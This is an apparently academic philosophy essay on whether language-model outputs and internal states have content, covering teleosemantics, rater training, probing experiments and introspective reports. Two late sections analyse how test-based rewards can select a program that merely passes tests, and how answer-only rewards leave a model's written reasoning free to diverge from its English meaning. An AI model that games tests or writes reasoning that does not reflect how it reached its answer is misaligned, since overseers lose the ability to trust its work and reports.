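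Shea mentions using a glow-worm as a switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark. This works only if the glow-worm responds to darkness. By contrast, two neighbours can agree that a red cloth on the fence means coffee is ready, and the cloth doesn't have to respond to anything. If one of them hangs it out too early, it still means coffee is ready.

A checker can give content to a random slip directly, by endorsing it. Suppose the woman at the window hands a walker a slip that reads "It is raining" to tell him that it is raining. She uses it as people use a greeting card, whose words they did not write. She has the intentions that Grice requires for speaker meaning, and the walker has to rely on her because a randomly printed slip is no evidence of rain.

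The checker can endorse the slip without knowing what the weather is. If her blinds are closed, she could hand it over as a guess, or she could use it to lie. She could even mean something different from what the English words mean. If she and the walker have agreed that "It is sunny" signals that the warden is coming, that is what she means when she hands him the slip.

Someone can sort slips without endorsing them. Suppose an employee puts the slips that match what she sees in one box and the rest in another, with no idea that anyone will read them. She judges whether each slip is true, but she isn't telling anybody anything. The club that employs her may still be telling walkers about the weather if it set up the boxes for that purpose. In version 2, the woman puts true slips in a tray. Whether she is endorsing them or only sorting them depends on what she intends the tray for, since her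 movements could be exactly the same either way.

A reader who merely interprets an output doesn't give it content either. Suppose a hiker finds the rock on which frost has cracked the words "It is raining", and it makes her think about rain. Her thought has content. If she sends a friend a photograph of the rock as a weather report, her message has content too, but the rock still has none.

*Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech* describes and rejects the view of the legal scholars Collins and Skover, who base free-speech protection for machine output on the value of the information to the people who receive it. The essay sides with Knapp and Michaels. Collins and Skover's approach may be reasonable as a legal proposal, since people lose something when a government blocks useful output, whether or not anybody meant anything by it. But it doesn't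 show that the output had a meaning before anyone read it.

### Names that nobody has used before

A name can't borrow its meaning from a language that doesn't contain it. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, a language model, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, and it can't have inherited this reference if no earlier text used it for him. In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

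Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that could supply the reference, and they find a difficulty with each candidate.

| Whose intentions | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| People who rate the model's answers during training | Models without this training also seem able to use new names to refer |
| The model's makers | Two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and one only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred |
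| The person who writes the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt by chance |
| The reader | Too many other things would have meaning as well |

The appeal to the makers' intentions is somewhat convincing in simpler cases. A very precise thermometer may display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the reading refers to that temperature because the thermometer's maker intended every reading to refer to the temperature displayed.

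Lederman and Mahowald consider the appeal to readers the most promising, but they test it with an imagined frog that evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like the English word "rain". An English speaker could learn about tomorrow's weather from the croak, but the frog would not have used an English word. On the consumer theory, the croak could still have original content about rain, not borrowed from English, if other frogs had evolved to act on it.

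The problem would disappear if the model had intentions of its own, and Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that it does. They also have some sympathy for the view that the new names don't refer to anything. The text might instead inherit a practice rather than a name. The sentences about Marion Starlight describe one man in familiar words, and English speakers often take a name introduced this way to stand for whoever fits the description. This practice might give a new name its reference, just as the bees' rule gives meaning to a dance no bee has performed before. This explanation would still need a theory of how a text can introduce a name without anyone intending it to, and standard accounts of naming don't provide one.

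A checker can solve the problem for a simple machine. Suppose a machine that strings letters together at random prints "Brindle is wet". The woman at the window decides to call the meadow below her Brindle, tells the farmer, and hands him the slip. The name now refers to the meadow because she gave it that use. Its random origin doesn't prevent this, just as a child's name still refers to the child if the parents chose it by sticking a pin in a book.

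## Applying the questions to trained language models

A random printer needs somebody to give the name "Brindle" a use. A language model produces words according to its parameters, adjustable numbers that correspond to the printer's dials. Large models have more than a hundred billion parameters, all set by training. Philosophers have applied teleosemantics to these models because training is a kind of selection: it keeps some settings because of the outputs they led to and discards others. On this approach, what the outputs might mean depends partly on what the training selected for.

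### What training selects

Most training starts with text that people wrote. Given part of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable in that context. The objective is to minimize the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word.

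Suppose that "The capital of Poland is" continues with "Warsaw" 95% of the time in the training text and with "Kraków" 5% of the time. A model that gives the two words exactly those probabilities has an average loss of

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

and no other pair of probabilities does better. A model that gives 5% to "Warsaw" and 95% to "Kraków" has a loss of 4.11 bits. It would have the same loss if Kraków really were the capital, because the formula contains only the frequencies of words.

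Companies usually train chatbots further on ratings. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one, often with instructions to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Companies use these choices to train a second network to predict which answer a person would prefer, then adjust the language model's parameters so that its answers score higher with this network. Some methods skip the second network and train the language model directly on the choices. Where a computer can check a result, for instance by running a program the model has written, the check can replace the rating.

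All this feedback changes the producer, as the supervisor's does in versions 4 and 5 of the printer. But someone who asks a finished model for ten answers and keeps the best one is like the woman in version 2. This selection changes what reaches the reader but not the model's parameters. So if learning can confer functions, as Shea and Garson hold, training can give functions to states inside the model, while picking among its answers cannot.

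### When Poland moves its capital

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) uses Shea's account of stabilized functions to work out what a model's task is.

1. Next-word training stabilises the production of probable text. Probable answers are often true, but if the most probable answer is false, this training does not register the fact.
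2. Raters reject unsuitable answers because they are unsuitable, so the unsuitability itself helps to cause the change in the model.
3. A model trained only on text therefore has the task of producing probable text, while ratings can give a model the task of producing suitable answers, including true ones.

Williams then supposes that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. The news has not spread, most people still write "Warsaw", and nobody has retrained the model, which also answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people would write.

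Raters approved the answer "Warsaw" when Warsaw was the capital of Poland. If the capital later moves, that history provides a standard for the rated model that the same answer no longer meets, much as a "raining" slip from the inherited hut can be false on the morning the cord snaps. A model trained only on text has no such standard for its answers as a whole. The sentence "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" would then be false from either model, because its words get their meaning from English, but Williams is asking about the states inside the model.

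Even a model that only predicts text might contain a record of the real capitals. To continue a passage by someone who knows little geography, it could start from the right answer and alter it. Or it could link the names of countries directly to the names that usually appear with them. We cannot tell which of these it does from the task of the whole model.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the distinction between the two kinds of training. It argues that models learn to predict tokens throughout training, so any implicit beliefs they have are about correlations between tokens. This fairly describes further training on example answers written by people, since there is again a correct next word to match. It describes training on ratings less well, because a rater judges a whole answer and no text supplies a correct next word. The model still produces its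 answer one token at a time, but that does not make its task token prediction.

The same paper compares a model with a woman who gives somebody directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. She interprets the question, has beliefs about the possible routes, and wants to answer sincerely, which together amount to an intention to communicate. If models have no such intentions, their outputs have no speaker meaning. That would leave open what the sentences mean in English and whether states inside the model have content.

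### Truth or the raters' beliefs

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that ratings can connect a model's internal states to the world. They require a state to carry information about something and to have been selected for carrying it. The information may arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Similarly, a model's training text comes from people who have dealt with the world.

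They describe a simplified case of selection in which judges compare answers only for factual accuracy. Training then favours internal states that help the model produce true answers, and these states survive because of the information they carry. The model may still make many mistakes, but its states have acquired a function, and whether they fulfil it depends on how the world is.

Grindrod objected that it would be odd if such a minor part of training determined whether models have content, when they are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that impressiveness and content are separate matters. This seems right, since the frog's fly detector has content despite being much less impressive than a language model.

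A more serious challenge comes from *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It concludes that states in models trained only on text represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training redirects these states towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. It adds that a model may not need states directed at the world to understand things.

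Raters who judge answers from memory reward a model for matching their beliefs, even where those beliefs are false. Suppose they judge answers to 100 factual questions, and all of them share a false belief about eight. They will approve every answer from a model that matches their beliefs, but only 92 from a model that matches the facts. They are in the same position as the supervisor who mistook fog for rain and turned up a dial for slips that were never true.

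On the other 92 questions, the ratings cannot separate the two. The raters approve of "Warsaw" because they believe it is the capital, and they believe this because it is. Both facts help to explain why the answer survived. The disagreement is therefore partly a case of horizontal indeterminacy, in which several stages of one causal chain are candidates for the content. A consumer whose needs depend on one particular stage could settle it. For example, someone travelling to an embassy needs the actual capital, whatever raters think. But travellers' successes did not shape the model unless somebody used them to train it.

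The case for content about the world also depends on how the raters check answers. It is much stronger if they look each answer up in a good atlas, because the facts can then correct an error in memory that would otherwise decide the rating. It is weakest where raters share a mistake they cannot discover, and the conference paper's conclusion looks more plausible in those cases.

### Does borrowing a connection count?

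Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, thinks that even accurate raters would not be enough. A frog that snaps at a pellet goes hungry, so the animal that has the state also suffers from the mistake, and the selection comes from the world. According to Cojocariu, a language model differs in three ways: it is trained on text, raters set the standard of accuracy, and success means producing adequate language. The model's connection with the world comes from people who have one.

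In Cojocariu's main example, settlers move to Mars with a language model trained on Earth. Their new lives change their language. "Outside" soon means a lethal vacuum, dust storms replace rain, and the meaning of "heavy" shifts with the weaker gravity. The model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air, and will keep doing so until it is trained on the settlers' own writing.

The Mars example illustrates well a producer that does not track its present surroundings, but it is less effective as an argument that the model's states have no content. A person who had never heard that the settlers were on Mars might give the same advice, and the advice would be bad because of what it was about. Teleosemantics allows a state to keep its content when conditions change. Cojocariu needs the stronger claim that there never was any content, which depends on whether a selected system must face the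 consequences itself. The standard definition does not require this. For example, a worker bee usually leaves no offspring, so selection shaped its dance mainly through the success of its colony.

Cojocariu also holds that real grounding is built up through experience, in encounters that matter to the organism, and that no test in language can distinguish it from a sufficiently good command of language. Anyone who accepts this will deny that language models have real grounding, whatever their training selects for. The theories discussed here have different requirements, and the Mars example gives no independent reason to adopt this one.

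Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that teleosemantics as a whole cannot explain how anything first came to represent. The theory explains why a state represents one thing and not another, but only in a system whose later stages already use its states as representations. If Wu is right, we cannot establish that a language model has representations by pointing to its training, because that would assume the model already uses its states as representations.

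The first clause of the standard definition answers this by requiring that we can describe the producer and consumer without mentioning meaning, as we can with the vervets. Wu, however, is interested in a more demanding standard, under which a state must play a part in processing that is sensitive to what the state is about, and the system's own organisation must be able to treat an error as an error. A theory can explain the content of an alarm call without explaining how a system meets that standard.

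Wu suggests looking at cases where the statistics of text don't match the facts of a domain, and cites several evaluations in which models did worse on such cases. Those evaluations date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Comparing a particular model's performance on these cases with its performance on others can still show what its success depends on.

### Identical models with different histories

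Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a version of Swampman for language models. Engineers normally set a new model's parameters at random before training. In this case, by an extraordinary coincidence, the random parameters match those of a fully trained model. The two models give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say the untrained model's states have no content, because no process selected them for anything. Even brief training would begin to give them content.

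In a variant of the case, next-word training alone happens to produce the same parameters that the other model acquired through text and ratings. The states that get their content from ratings in the rated model then lack that content in the unrated one, though nobody could tell from the two files which was which. A copy of the rated model's file is a different case, because it was made from the original and so shares its history.

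*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes defining a system's functions without reference to its history. On this view, a system has a *deployment function* to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict words. A part of the system has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function by doing F.

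A part can have a function even if nobody knows what it does. Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The builders knew nothing about these minerals, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, and the paper argues that the minerals' function was therefore to form these plates. This answers Hurshman's objection that engineers cannot give functions to network parts they do not understand.

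The lucky model would acquire such functions as soon as a company put it to work. The random printer would not, even if its owner wanted it to report the weather, because no part of its circuit helps it do so. The theory also suits researchers who want to know why a model fails at its present job rather than what its training rewarded.

Appealing to a deployment function has a drawback for anyone looking for original content, because such a function depends on what people intend, as the coin detector's did in Panama. In Lederman and Mahowald's case of two teams that build the same model for different purposes, the same internal state may represent a city in one team's chatbot and a pattern of words in the other team's copy. That is acceptable for derived content, but the content then depends as much on the teams as on the model.

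### When the checker runs the code

Suppose a model has to write a program that finds the largest number in a list. A computer runs the program on twenty lists and rewards the model if all twenty results are right. The reward depends on these results rather than on a rater's opinion of the program, which could be mistaken.

People's beliefs still enter through the tests. A program meant to find the largest number in a list might start with zero as the largest so far and replace it whenever it meets a larger one. It works on every list that contains a positive number, but given −5, −2 and −9, it returns 0 instead of −2. If the test writer never thought of lists like this, the program earns the same reward as a correct one, because the training selects only for passing the tests.

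A program is also closer to an instruction than to a report, so it can work or fail without being true or false. Any report is in the comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer ignores when it runs the code. Suppose the faulty program includes the comment "Returns the largest number in any list". This is false, but replacing it with a true comment would not change any test result, so the check does not train the model to write true comments. The comments get their meaning from English, and any tendency to write true ones must come from elsewhere in the training.

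Running code during training selects a disposition in the model. When the model runs its program during use, reads the result and then writes its answer, the answer can depend on what the program just did.

### How far "text only" still applies

The best-known argument that language models cannot represent the world depends on the assumption that they have no such channels. In a 2020 thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in two English speakers' messages, then cuts the cable and sends plausible replies. It has never come across a coconut and has had no way to connect the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus would not understand its own messages, and that a model trained only on text would be in the same position.

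The data-processing inequality, which limited what the printer's slips could carry, makes part of this argument exact. A model that receives only a request for today's weather can carry no more information about that weather than the request does, which may be none. A request that mentions a wet umbrella carries some, so text can itself be a channel. A weather service that the model can consult is a better channel, as is a photograph of the valley.

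Many current systems have channels of this kind, so they are no longer text only. Such a channel lets a system's states track the world, but whether those states also have content about it depends on how training used the channel. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that training CLIP to match pictures with their captions gave its states any function beyond that matching. In other systems, engineers keep a trained language model's parameters fixed and train only a connection that feeds images into it. Any content the model's states have about the world must then come mostly from the earlier training on text.

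In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe systems for which this is no longer true. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from images, language, the state of a robot's body and records of its movements. Some of their internal states survive training because they help the robot bring about a particular result. This case is close to that of the monkey whose visual system guides its hand, and neither the octopus example nor Cojocariu's complaint about text applies to it directly.

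The post also discusses whether the content belongs to the model, the whole arrangement or one part of it when a model works with a memory, a search engine and a program that runs code. As with the hut, the answer depends on what the selection acted on. If a company trained the model and the search engine together on the accuracy of their joint answers, the pair can plausibly count as the producer. If a user connected them yesterday, the pair tracks more than the model does alone, but it has not been selected as a pair.

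### Changing a model's internal states

Experiments on a model's internal states can show which of them affect its answers. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave models the capital of France as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model's state at any stage is a vector, or list of numbers. At certain stages the model added another vector to its state, and its leading answer then changed from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

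The experimenters then added the same vector elsewhere. When a model was about to produce "China", adding the vector made it produce "Beijing" instead, and "Somalia" became "Mogadishu". They also did this for two other tasks, and with prompts that did not suggest the original task. The table shows how often the intervention had no real effect.

| Task | Same task in the prompt | No hint of the task in the prompt |
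|---|---|---|
| Naming a capital | 37% | 20% |
| Changing to capital letters | 4% | 5% |
| Putting a verb in the past tense | 19% | 22% |

When the model failed, it usually gave the country's name instead of the capital, but sometimes it gave an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues think that capitals were harder because some countries, particularly those that seldom appeared in the training text, were not linked firmly enough with their capitals there. The way the model splits names into tokens also caused some failures.

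The study shows that a relation between the model's internal states affects its output, which is necessary for the model to use that relation. It does not show whether the relation stands for the link between a country and its capital or for the habit of mentioning two names together. The failures with rarely mentioned countries fit the second reading, but they are also compatible with the first, since people too know least about the countries they seldom hear of. The experiment also does not address what the word "Warsaw" means.

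Similarity between a model's states and the world is weaker evidence. Williams describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that three language models responded to the names of similar colours with similar internal states. The match with a standard map of colours was modest but statistically significant, and it could exist because people write about similar colours in similar ways. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the same point about findings that large models come to resemble each other internally. Close agreement between two models does not settle what either represents. They also report that many of the resemblances disappeared when other researchers corrected for the greater number of chance matches in larger models.

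In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested whether the resemblance between a language model's internal states and the map of the world affects the model's answers. As Williams explains, they trained a separate program, called a probe, to read a city's latitude and longitude from the model's state just after it had processed the city's name. When they pushed that state away from the one the probe associated with the true location and asked for the country, accuracy fell sharply. Pushing the state towards the true location helped only a little, perhaps because the model was already doing about as well as it could.

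This is directly relevant to tracking, since the answers depended on a state that varies with where cities are. Williams has two reservations. First, the models had been trained only to predict text, so Chen and colleagues should have measured whether the answers became less probable as text, not whether they became less accurate. Second, they tested only the resemblance to geography. A better experiment would vary the match with geography and the match with word patterns separately, to find out which matters more. It would need cases where the two differ, as they may for Australia, whose name probably appears more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

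Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a clearer result from Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. It learned from transcripts of games and received no description of the board or the rules. Researchers found that its internal states recorded whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they changed the record of one square, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using that record. Later analyses suggest that it relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent method.

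Othello is unusual, however, because the list of moves completely determines the position, whereas a text about Poland does not determine where Poland's capital is in the same way. The experiment therefore supports the claim that next-word training can produce states about something other than words, but it gives only limited support to the same claim about ordinary text. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict the claim to domains with a suitable structure.

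### Working that nobody checks

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and training can reward them for the final answer alone. The reasoning then resembles the comments in a program, except that the model reads what it has written, so the words may affect the answer and therefore the reward.

Suppose version 5 of the printer prints a private slip and reads it before choosing the weather slip. At low pressure it prints "Pressure is low" on the private slip and responds to that with "It is raining" on the weather slip. A second printer prints "Pressure is high" on its private slip at low pressure, and also responds with "It is raining". The supervisor sees only the weather slips, so both printers earn the same rewards. Checking the final answer therefore selects for private slips that help the printer get the answer right, regardless of what those slips mean in English.

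On the consumer theory, the private slips could still have original content. The later stage of the printer is their consumer, and its response has succeeded when it was raining. In the second printer, a slip that is false in English would function correctly. Language models first learn from text in which people's reasoning usually means what it appears to mean, so they do not start from arbitrary codes. That is a reason to expect some agreement between what a model's reasoning says in English and how the model uses it, but rewards for the answer do not enforce that agreement.

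An experimenter could replace the model's reasoning with reasoning from an unrelated problem. If the answer stayed the same, it would not have depended on the content of the reasoning. If the answer changed, it would have depended on the words, though perhaps not on their English meaning. To test that, the experimenter could change one step, say from "12 apples" to "15 apples", and see whether the answer changed by the amount a reader would expect. These tests show whether the reasoning is evidence of how the model reached its answer, but neither is needed to find out what the sentences mean in English.

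### Reports on an internal state

A model that writes "I am thinking about the sea" seems to describe itself. The sentence is meaningful in English, and ratings could easily favour it where it sounded natural. But a rater who sees only the text cannot compare it with the model's internal state, so her approval does not select for true reports over equally plausible false ones.

The report might still be accurate if the state it describes helps to produce it. Experimenters can test this by changing the state, as Merullo and colleagues did with their vectors. If the change only makes the model use more words about the sea, that doesn't show that the model is reporting the state. A drunk man's slurred speech depends on how much he has drunk, but he isn't reporting it. The experimenter would have to ask the model whether anything unusual was present, include trials with no change, and check that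 the model answered correctly before its earlier words revealed the topic.

Suppose that in such a test the model reported the sea in 30 of 100 trials where the experimenter had added the corresponding state, and in 3 of 100 trials where the experimenter had not. A report would then multiply the odds that the state was present by ten. The absence of a report would multiply them by 0.70/0.97, or about 0.72, so the experimenter would learn very little from it. These results would make the report useful evidence in that setting, but they would not show that it was useful evidence about a different state, or in a conversation where the user had just mentioned the beach.
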